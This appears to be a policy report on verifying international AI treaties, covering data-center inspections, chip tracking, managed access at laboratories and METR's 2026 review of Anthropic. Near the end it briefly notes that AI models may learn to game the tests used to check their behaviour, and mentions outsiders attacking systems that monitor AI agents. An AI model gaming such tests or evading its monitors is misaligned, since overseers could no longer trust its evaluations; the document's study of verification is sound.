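A treaty might cap the number of AI chips a state may own, or forbid training runs that use more than a set number of arithmetic operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states declare their large clusters of chips and what they use them for. A state could then cheat by lying about a declared job, running an undeclared job on a declared cluster, or keeping a whole cluster secret. The proposal covers only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months.

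At a suspected undeclared site, inspectors would first want to know whether the building contains a cluster. Racks, heavy power cables and large cooling systems are hard to mistake for anything else up close.

At a declared site, inspectors would count the chips and check their type. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest giving each chip a unique identifier, which inspectors could compare with the state's declared inventory. Inspectors could also check that the chips are approved models, that nobody has tampered with them, and that their total computing power is below the agreed limit.

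Finding a forbidden training run is harder, because the same chips can do permitted work such as weather forecasting, and a rack looks the same either way. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity. A state could falsify the logs or hide some of the hardware.

Inspectors can be deceived even when they are only counting chips. American officials already inspect data centers abroad to check that exported chips are where their owners say they are. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already shipped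 to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. A state could use similar replicas to hide that it had moved chips from a declared data center to a secret one.

Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check their hosts' credentials, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works. A stronger check is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using a secret key built into it. This takes longer, so inspectors might read serial numbers first and test only some of the chips this way.

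### What the proposals say about access

A draft treaty accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superhuman AI. Article X of the treaty would let a new international agency, the ISIA, carry out challenge inspections when it has credible information about dangerous AI activities. The procedure differs in several ways from the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

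| | Chemical Weapons Convention | *Article X* |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | Three-quarters can stop an inspection | A majority must approve it |
| Longest wait for access to an undeclared site | 120 hours from notice | 24 hours from the agency's call |
| People leaving the site | Exempt from inspection | Subject to inspection |
| Inspectors | The Director-General chooses them | The requesting and inspected states must both approve them |
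| Number of inspections | No limit | 20 a year in each state, unless the Council changes this |

The shorter wait and the right to search people make the draft tougher, but the vote weakens it because the accuser would need a majority before an inspection could start. The accused state could also delay an inspection by rejecting inspectors. To prevent this, the draft would have the agency keep lists of approved inspectors in advance.

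The draft does not provide for managed access. It requires inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information and to tell the Council only what is relevant to the treaty. These rules protect secrets only after inspectors have seen them, and that did not satisfy the governments that negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention. An intelligence agency with its own AI cluster would probably object even more strongly.

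*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare training runs above a certain size. A joint secretariat would receive narrow reports on how each side used its chips, and would request managed access when the evidence suggested a violation. Daley warns that inspectors could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites support national security work. The inspected state should therefore be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley considers it still conjecture whether this can work against a hostile government.

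Other researchers would rely more on machines than on visitors. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover it. They conclude that states could not verify rules on data center computations today but could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme in the report would put special verification hardware in data centers and use a "mutually verified data center", checked by both sides, to test secret data without revealing it.

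Baker and colleagues also prefer automated tests, and would let people examine a state's code directly only as a late step in resolving a suspicion. Before that, the verifying side would ask for clarification, then investigate the suspect site more intensively. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, treats oversight as one of three complementary approaches, alongside proofs and verification built into infrastructure. It stresses that the methods vary in maturity.

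Past treaties offer some guidance on who should carry out inspections. *Who Watches?*, which Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues presented at an Uppsala University event in April 2026, analysed 99 verification arrangements in arms control agreements. International bodies carried out only 21% of all the arrangements, but nine of the 13 that involved challenges. Thirteen cases are too few to show that such bodies inspect better, but governments have evidently preferred them for adversarial inspections.

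### Covers, screens and yes-or-no tests

Paragraph 48 of the chemical weapons inspection rules lets a state cover computers, log them off and turn off "data indicating devices". These measures usually do little to hinder inspectors at a chemical plant, who are looking for chemical weapons, but they would hinder inspectors more at a data center, where the computers are what they need to examine.

Logging off would keep inspectors from seeing which programs are running and what the machines did last week. A state could also turn off devices such as power meters, temperature displays and network monitors, which show how hard the chips are working. Shutting the machines down completely would also erase their working memory, which holds the programs and data in use. A version of the rule for data centers would have to forbid shutdowns after the state receives notice, unless the state first saved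 a sealed copy of what was running. The state could still log off ordinary accounts, as long as it let inspectors read the agreed records.

Removing papers is less of a problem. A data center can put away contracts with unrelated customers and its alarm system plans. But its electricity bills, chip invoices and repair records could reveal undeclared hardware, so it should not be able to lock these away without offering something in return.

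Covers also remain useful. A cover over the pipes and pumps could protect a company's valuable cooling design while inspectors count the racks. Many data centers rent space to several customers, who keep their equipment in separate locked cages. One customer might be a bank or a military agency with no connection to the accusation, and cloth over its cage would hide what kind of equipment it uses.

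The inspectors then have to rule out a forbidden cluster behind the cloth. At chemical sites they can sometimes do this by measuring the covered object. At a data center they could also measure the object's electricity supply. One widely used Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips and draws about 120 kilowatts, so a forbidden run on 3,600 chips would need 50 such racks and about 6 megawatts. If the cables into a covered military cage can carry only 200 kilowatts, the cage can run only one of these racks at full power. The host could prove this limit by letting inspectors trace the cables and read the meter, without showing them the machines.

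This argument fails for a military cage with a 10-megawatt supply. The host would have to offer evidence of what the chips were doing, which is what a military customer would least like to reveal. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A state that did this would have fewer such cages to account for to inspectors.

Yes-or-no tests, like the blinded analyses of chemical samples, could help in the cages that remain. Wasil and colleagues want inspectors at data centers to learn whether an unauthorised training run is under way but not exactly what tasks the chips perform. One way is Confidential Computing, a feature of some chips that lets a program approved by both sides examine encrypted data and release only an agreed result, which could be as short as "compliant" or "not compliant".

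This approach has two problems. Baker and colleagues think the security features of current AI chips are probably not robust enough, and a state that could break them could produce any answer it liked. The test also needs something definite to detect. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, points out that a cluster can train medical models as well as cyberweapons, so inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of whether a substance is present. A limit on the number of operations avoids that judgement, but developers keep finding ways to achieve more with the same computing power, so a limit that catches every dangerous run this year might miss some next year.

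The last resort in paragraph 48 is to admit only one inspector. Counting racks takes little expertise, so the host could let the whole team do it but allow only one specialist to read the logs. That specialist would need to know a lot about how companies train models, and so would recognise their secrets. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A company might reasonably worry that the specialist would soon leave to work for a competitor.

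### Choosing racks at random

Random selective access suits data centers better than it suited the laboratory at Chamberlain, because a data center may have a thousand nearly identical racks.

The earlier formula for rooms and bunkers also applies to racks. Suppose inspectors check 60 of 1,000 racks, each holding 72 chips.

| Offending racks | Chips in them | Chance of checking at least one |
|---|---|---|
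| 1 | 72 | 6% |
| 5 | 360 | 27% |
| 10 | 720 | 46% |
| 25 | 1,800 | 79% |
| 50 | 3,600 | 96% |

Large-scale training takes thousands of chips, so a forbidden run at a single site would probably occupy dozens of racks. By contrast, a state could put its whole chemical weapons stockpile in one room. Checking 60 racks would let the host keep the other 94% closed. If each check took half an hour, one pair of inspectors would need 30 hours, so two pairs could finish within the 84 hours allowed for a chemical inspection.

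The method is much less effective if the work is spread over several data centers. If a state divided its 50 racks equally among ten sites of this size, inspectors who visited one site would have only a 27% chance of checking an offending rack. Harack and colleagues assume that distributed training will lose little efficiency. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Inspectors might therefore have to visit small data centers as well as large ones.

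The percentages also depend on what inspectors are checking. Serial numbers stay with the hardware, and the operator can't swap a thousand heavy racks while inspectors are selecting some at random. But the operator can remove a program from a rack within minutes. If the operator learns which 60 racks the inspectors have chosen and stops the forbidden job on them, the chance of detecting it falls from 96% to zero.

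Sealing the doors would stop someone from moving a crate of shells, but the operator of a data center could still move a job over the network. The data center would therefore have to lock its records before the inspectors draw the racks to check. It could give them a digital fingerprint of each rack's activity log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the log. The inspectors would then draw 60 racks and compare their logs with the codes.

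Inspectors could also ask about the past, such as what a particular rack was doing at three o'clock in the morning nine days earlier, because an operator can stop a current job but cannot move work that has already run. For this to work, the data center would have to hand over the fingerprints of its logs regularly, before anyone accused it. Otherwise it could rewrite a log as soon as it received notice and then fingerprint the new version.

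A log can also be false from the start. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning random segments of a declared training run on trusted chips to check whether the results roughly match. They caution that a state might be able to fake results it never computed, and that researchers still need to develop more tests to detect this.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a version of random selection that needs no visit. The US government would pick serial numbers from a registry and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. A chip smuggled abroad would be hard to return in time. The burden should be small, since one study of 1,056 AI chips found that their data center already replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of faults. But returning a chip proves only that it was nearby, and the method cannot find chips that were never in the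 registry.

### Five days' warning

Data center operators would need only minutes to stop a training run, far less than the 120 hours that the Chemical Weapons Convention can give a state. Deleting a large amount of data can take longer, but if the data is encrypted, they can make all of it unreadable by destroying the key.

Operators may prefer to let the training run finish. If notice arrives on day 85 of a 90-day run, the model will be ready by the time inspectors enter. Operators can then copy it elsewhere and wipe the machines. Daley wants a rapid challenge process because, he argues, a regime that detects a run only after someone has copied the finished model provides information but no warning.

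The 24-hour limit in *Article X* would leave less time to finish a run or remove hardware, but still enough time to delete files. Even inspectors who arrived without notice would probably be too late, because an operator could delete the files while the inspectors showed their papers at the gate. A shorter deadline therefore mainly protects physical evidence.

Some of that evidence is easier to move than a chemical reactor. A 72-chip rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so four large trucks could carry 50 of them (about 70 tonnes). Disconnecting the racks from their power and cooling in the 24 hours before anyone has to record departing vehicles would be difficult but perhaps possible. The state would still have to explain an empty hall with cabling for 6 megawatts and disconnected cooling pipes.

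Baker and colleagues suggest an emergency measure that the Chemical Weapons Convention lacks. In extreme cases, the verifying side could demand that a state switch off some or all of its clusters during an investigation. The shutdown would stop a nearly finished run on any declared cluster, though at a high economic cost. It would have to include making a sealed copy of the machines' memory, because switching them off would otherwise destroy evidence the shutdown was meant to preserve. It would not affect a cluster whose existence the state denied.

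### Watching what leaves by cable

The most valuable thing that could leave a data center is a file. A model of a trillion numbers, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte. It would pass through a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds, or fit on a drive in an employee's pocket. *Article X* would let officials search the employee, but it does not mention network traffic.

An equivalent of exit monitoring would put recording devices on every cable connecting the data center to the outside world. Most traffic is encrypted, so the devices would show how much data left, when, and to which address, but not what it contained. A one-terabyte transfer just after notice of an inspection arrived would look suspicious, but an honest company might be moving its customers' data to another site so that they could keep working.

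Limiting the flow of data out of the site would be more effective than measuring it. At 10 megabits per second, transferring the same model out would take more than nine days, longer than the six and a half days inspectors have (72 hours at the perimeter and 84 hours inside). Scher and Thiergart describe a permanent version of this limit, in which chips in a small group could exchange data quickly with one another, but their connection to the outside would be too slow for training across several groups. That connection could still carry text answers to users, which require much less data.

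A temporary limit could still disrupt a data center that stores films or scientific data for customers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, exit monitoring "may not unreasonably hamper or delay the normal operation of the facility", and a host could cite a similar rule against almost any useful limit. The limit would also come too late if it began when the inspectors arrived, which can be 48 hours after the state receives notice.

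Chemical inspectors are not allowed to check incoming traffic, but at a data center, an engineer in another city could send a command to erase the logs. Inspectors would need to record incoming commands too, or have the host block remote control of the machines that hold the evidence.

### What would remain

If a state stopped the run and deleted its files, the chips would probably still be there. Their number would show what the site was capable of, though not what it had done.

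Power records would show more, and the electricity company may hold its own copies, which the operator cannot erase. Wasil and colleagues think that inspectors could roughly estimate how many operations a data center carried out from its energy use. If a supposedly idle hall drew 6 megawatts for three months, its owner would need to explain why. A sharp drop in power use within an hour of the notice could also suggest that the operator was hiding something, although an honest operator might switch machines off to prepare for visitors.

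The estimate is much less useful when the forbidden job is a small part of a busy site. Fifty racks out of 1,000 would account for only 5% of the electricity, and inspectors may not know to within 5% how much power the declared jobs should have used. Meters on individual racks would make the extra work easier to spot. Baker and colleagues propose comparing such readings with the state's declarations to look for jobs that seem unnecessarily slow or chips that use more power than their declared work requires. They note that the method still has unsolved technical problems and that a small violation could fall within its margin of error.

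Protected logs would be the best evidence of what the chips did. They could come from the chips or from separate devices that sample the data passing between chips. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides examine the design of these devices, because a state would fear that they could also spy on it or sabotage its cluster. Tamper-evident cases and random inspections would help the other side trust the readings.

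All of this equipment has to be in place before a suspicion arises. Chemical inspectors can bring their instruments with them because a pipe may keep traces of what flowed through it, but a chip keeps no lasting physical trace of last month's calculations. Without protected logs, an inspection team may be able to establish little more than how many chips a data center has and how much electricity it used.

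### Sites without monitors

Once a data center has such equipment, there may be little reason to send inspectors on a special visit. An 84-hour inspection covers less than 1% of a year, whereas meters and loggers run all the time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously.

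Andersson Sundén and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from past arms control treaties, in which international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. They propose a global monitoring network as the first layer of an AI treaty, with on-site inspections as a backstop. Some anomalies in the data would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so the system would not have to wait for a government to make an accusation. They argue that formal challenges tend to go unused when a violator has a powerful protector, and the record of the Chemical Weapons Convention supports this.

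Inspectors cannot install monitors at a site they do not know about. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), secret data centers are the most difficult challenge for an agreement restricting AI research, because a state could use them to test ideas and to run AI systems that do research themselves. The IAEA had a similar failure when it did not detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before 1991. Avellar and Grunewald attribute this partly to the agency's heavy reliance on routine checks at particular facilities.

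Sending inspectors to a secret site requires some idea of where it is. Satellites can detect the heat of a large data center, but a state could put one underground or inside another facility that uses a lot of energy. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide one under the sea, and says it is unclear whether anyone could build one there big enough to train leading models. Baker and colleagues therefore treat inspections for hidden clusters as a supplement to other methods. The limit in *Article X* would also matter. If inspectors had 100 equally suspicious buildings in one country and could visit 20 a year, they would have a 20% chance of reaching the right one in the first year.

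Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record the chips at the factory, count them at data centers and install cameras to check that they stay there. The time a chip takes to answer signals from servers at known places can also show roughly where it is, because replies from farther away take longer. A chip in a secret cluster would not answer, so inspectors would know that it was missing but not where it was.

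Continuous monitoring and challenge inspections can therefore complement each other. Managed access works worst at a declared data center, where inspectors need to know what the chips have been computing and the state can use covers or blank screens to hide it. Continuous monitoring can provide most of the verification there. At an undeclared site, inspectors first need to establish whether a large cluster exists, and a state can often let them do so without revealing much else. It can let them measure the power supply, inspect the cooling system and look through a door. If the treaty makes an undeclared cluster a violation in itself, deleting the files does not help the state, because the chips themselves are evidence of the violation.

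A state that split its secret cluster into many small ones would be harder to catch. Five racks use about 600 kilowatts, which would not stand out at a factory or a hospital, and inspectors would have to find many such sites to show that they formed one cluster. But the state would still need thousands of chips. If a registry showed that 3,600 were missing, the state could resolve the suspicion by producing them, but not by opening one legitimate building to inspectors.

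## Managed access at AI laboratories

Inspectors at a data center can at least count the chips and read the electricity meters. A government that suspects a foreign AI laboratory will often want to know other things, such as what a new model can do, how the staff trained it, or whether they are working on a method that a treaty forbids. The evidence for these is mostly information rather than physical equipment, and the laboratory wants to keep much of it secret.

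Managed access depends on hosts being able to separate their secrets from the evidence. A cover can hide the details of a nuclear warhead while inspectors look for nerve gas shells. An AI laboratory can't cover its model weights this way, because the weights are both the best evidence of what it has built and a secret that must be protected. They are the numbers, often more than a trillion, that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who copies them has the model. Training code shows whether the staff followed the rules, but it also shows a competitor how to train a similar model. A page of research results can reveal both that the staff tried a forbidden method and that it works.

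### What to withhold, what to check and what to read

The laboratory can withhold secrets that have nothing to do with the accusation, such as its contracts with customers. Inspectors might still need a total, like the number of chips that served customers last month, because a laboratory could pass off a forbidden training run as customer work.

Inspectors can check some evidence, most clearly model weights, without seeing it. If the laboratory gave an inspectorate a digital fingerprint of the weights when it declared a model, inspectors can check during the inspection that the fingerprint still matches. A match shows that the file is the same without revealing the numbers in it. Inspectors can also have the laboratory run tests on the model and show them only the scores. No inspector could memorise a trillion numbers, so to protect the weights the laboratory mainly has to prevent copying.

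Inspectors must read the remaining evidence to judge it. If researchers are accused of finding a forbidden way for AI systems to improve their successors, the proof may be a research notebook describing the experiments. Blacking out the method would remove the evidence, and a fingerprint would show only that nobody had changed the notebook.

How much inspectors need to read, and so how intrusive an inspection is, depends partly on what the treaty bans. If it only limits the size of training runs, meters and logs may be enough, and inspectors may not need to see researchers' notebooks. If it bans a kind of research, those notebooks may be the main evidence.

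### The warhead in the container

Inspectors who verify that a state has dismantled a nuclear warhead have a similar problem, because the object they have to identify is secret. Britain and Norway began working on this together in 2007. Their joint working paper, *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010), describes two exercises based on an imaginary treaty. Torland, a nuclear power, has promised to dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs and invites inspectors from Luvania, which has no nuclear weapons, to follow one bomb through the process.

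Norway played Torland and Britain played Luvania, so each government saw the problem from the other's side. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the bomb's plutonium core. The inspectors toured a mock weapons laboratory in Norway in December 2008 and returned in June 2009 for the dismantlement, which took several days.

The hosts took away phones and watches, searched the inspectors with metal detectors and (in theory) made them change clothes. They issued numbered notepads and read the notes before releasing them. Host staff supplied and operated the equipment in the secure area, under the inspectors' supervision. The inspectors could use their own computers only in an office outside it.

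The bomb's core stayed in sealed containers whenever the inspectors were present. To check a container, they used an "information barrier", a radiation detector connected to a simple computer that both countries had designed. A green light meant the container held the declared type of radioactive material, and a red light meant it held too little or none. The computer then deleted its data. Between checks, the inspectors relied on cameras and seals marked with random patterns of glitter, which they photographed and later compared.

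The light was green all four times. The inspectors were highly confident that the declared object had gone through the whole process, and the hosts were satisfied that they had protected their secrets. But some seals peeled off the painted walls, and covers over the dismantling tools could have hidden radioactive material. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised.

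A larger problem was that nobody could confirm the object had been an Odin bomb. The green light showed only that the container held the right kind of material. The two governments called this the "initialisation problem" and left it unsolved.

A third exercise in Britain in December 2010 was less friendly. *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors During Warhead Dismantlement Verification* describes how the British hosts, under instructions to put security first, refused to provide maps and limited each visit to four inspectors and 75 minutes. The Norwegian inspectors thought the limit applied only to time in the storage room, but the hosts counted all time in the building, so changing into protective clothing left less time for the inspection.

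An AI laboratory could use a similar barrier. A computer that both sides had designed would test the model for dangerous skills and light a green lamp if the score was below an agreed limit. But the laboratory could present an older, weaker model. This initialisation problem is worse than with a warhead, because copying a file of weights is much easier than making a second plutonium core. Seals and cameras could show that nobody had changed one copy, but not that the staff had no others. Inspectors would need to link the file to something harder to fake, such as protected logs of the training run or the model that employees use every day.

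### What METR could say about Anthropic

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic voluntarily let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examine its research. METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluators spent 12 August to 29 October at the company, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and were not paid, though they could use Anthropic's models for free. At 40 hours a week, the team's work comes to about 1,100 hours, compared with 840 for a team of 30 in an 84-hour challenge inspection.

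Anthropic showed METR information that companies rarely share with outsiders. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of this information, which includes data on training methods and computing power, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

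METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the two sides had agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

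METR could still publish its main conclusion. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. It also guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up.

METR's confidence that progress had accelerated rested partly on evidence that readers could not see. Using a combined index of test scores, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader with only the published scores could therefore believe that progress had hardly accelerated. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

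METR's access was probably most useful for checking what Anthropic had told the public. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document described a speed-up of more than two as plausible. METR could correct the public statement without publishing the private version. It calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

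This arrangement persuades only people who trust METR. Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that withholding material from publication did not justify withholding it from a committee (Byrne, 2026, same title).

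An inspection between states would be harder than this in most ways. METR was a guest, and nobody had accused Anthropic of breaking a treaty. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, whereas a guilty government would want inspectors to reach the wrong conclusion. METR also had eleven weeks, while chemical inspectors have three and a half days. But METR had less power than chemical inspectors in two respects. Anthropic had the last word on redactions, whereas the OPCW's staff can sometimes refuse an inspected state's request to cut something from a report. And no treaty obliged Anthropic to offer other evidence in place of what it withheld.

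### Talking to staff and auditing records

Interviews can reveal a lot without exposing methods. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher said some experiments had not seemed worth a day or two of programming, but staff now tested many more ideas because AI helped with the programming. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress. Neither answer would help a competitor much, and the disagreement gave METR a reason not to accept a single explanation.

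Staff are less reliable when they estimate the effect of their work. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Even if that figure was right, the company's models would not necessarily improve 12 times faster, because employees may still have to wait for training runs to finish.

In an inspection between states, staff may also be afraid to speak. An official who is in the room to keep engineers from giving away secrets may also keep them from reporting a violation. Inspectors could instead interview people separately and ask who worked on a project, when it started and who approved it. Honest answers would reveal little about the project's methods, while staff with a cover story would have to agree on many details in advance.

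Record audits can catch mistakes as well as lies. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. A reader who sees only a company's summary would have trouble finding a miscount like this.

At a suspect laboratory, auditors could add up the computing time assigned to each project and compare the total with the data center's logs. If the projects account for only 80% of the logged time, the laboratory has to explain the rest. This reveals how the laboratory divides its resources, which is sensitive, but not how any project works. A careful violator would record the forbidden work under the name of a permitted project. The totals would then match, so someone would have to look at what the project did.

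### One cleared inspector

The laboratory could let a single inspector look, after a security check that both governments accept. Outsiders working alone or in pairs have recently found problems inside AI companies. METR's *Updates*, a list of its work, describes how one staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported similar results at OpenAI.

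These cases are more encouraging about whether inspectors can get access than about whether they can prove what they found. A company can confirm a security hole by repeating the attack, but nobody could confirm a lone inspector's report about a notebook, or about a valve in a chemical plant. Two inspectors, one acceptable to each government, would be more convincing if they agreed. If they disagreed, other governments would know little more than before. The inspectors could record exactly which pages they relied on and leave sealed copies at the laboratory, so that a later panel could read the same evidence.

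### Answers from the laboratory's own machines

Inspectors could write a program to search the code instead of reading it themselves. The laboratory would run the program on its own computers and release only the answer, such as whether the code for a training run contains a step that the treaty bans. Both sides would examine the program before it runs, since inspectors could hide a request for secrets in it.

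The inspectors also have to trust the computer. A procedure from the third British-Norwegian exercise could partly address this. The hosts presented a batch of seals, and the inspectors picked two sets at random. They took one set away to dismantle and test, and the other went on the container. Inspectors at a laboratory could do the same with a batch of identical computers. But this can easily go wrong. In the exercise, both sides lost sight of the second set of seals at some points before using it.

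Inspectors using a genuine computer can still get a useless answer if the laboratory supplies the wrong files. A search of the official code will not find a forbidden step that a researcher keeps on a laptop. Test scores have a similar weakness. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the tests companies use to check their behaviour.

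Answers that are harmless individually can also together reveal a secret. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possibilities, so 20 answers can single out one among about a million (2^20 = 1,048,576). An inspector who asked whether a training run used more than a certain amount of data, then kept adjusting the amount, would soon know almost exactly how much it used. The laboratory would therefore want to limit the number of questions and see the whole list before answering any. The UK-Norway Initiative recommended something similar for warhead inspections, where hosts might agree to requests only "in principle" until they had collected them all.

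### The inspector who remembers an idea

Checking inspectors' notepads works for drawings and measurements, but inspectors can remember an idea without writing it down. In AI research, a valuable idea may fit in a sentence, such as which of three training methods worked. Knowing that the other two failed is also valuable because it could save a competitor months of work.

METR has rules to stop its staff from leaking confidential information. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and codenames for unreleased models, such as "playful-panda". New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. The rules also cover indirect leaks. Employees should not confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because someone could work out by elimination which models it can access. The rules list betting on public prediction markets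 as another risk when employees may have inside knowledge of the subject.

Such rules can keep a careful inspector from talking, but can't erase what the inspector has learned. An inspector who later joins a competitor may avoid a failed method without remembering where the warning came from. The laboratory would struggle to prove a leak, because the competitor could have reached the same result on its own. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. This helps keep their judgement independent, but does not stop them from working for a rival.

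An inspectorate could pay its specialists well and bar them from working for AI developers for a few years after they leave, by which time the methods they saw might be out of date. It could also divide the work, so that one inspector reads the code and another the results. This would keep either from learning the whole method, but they might then fail to notice that it was forbidden. Between rival states, even a long employment ban may not be enough, since an inspector's own government could demand a private report.

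### Deciding whether research is forbidden

Even if the laboratory accepts all these risks and lets an expert read everything, the expert may still be unable to tell whether the research is forbidden. A more efficient training method, like the chips it runs on, can be used for medicine as well as cyberweapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar difficulty because it judges chemicals by their purpose, but the quantity of a chemical can help show its purpose, and a research idea has no such quantity. For example, a laboratory that needs a few grams of a nerve agent to test protective masks does not need ten tons.

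Cotra argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too young to support much of the current talk about "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standard safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. METR's work at Anthropic supports this. The evaluators had a cooperative host and plenty of time, and were estimating a speed-up, which is simpler than judging the purpose of research. Even so, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and according to Brinsa, METR's team was not unanimous. Inspectors from rival governments would probably disagree more.

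A treaty could avoid some of these arguments by banning something that inspectors can count or date. It might require laboratories to register every experiment in which AI systems develop other AI systems using more than a certain amount of computing power. An unregistered experiment would then be a violation whatever its purpose, and inspectors would need to read only enough to establish what kind of experiment it was. The rule would burden honest laboratories with paperwork and miss experiments below the limit, including any that produced an important idea.
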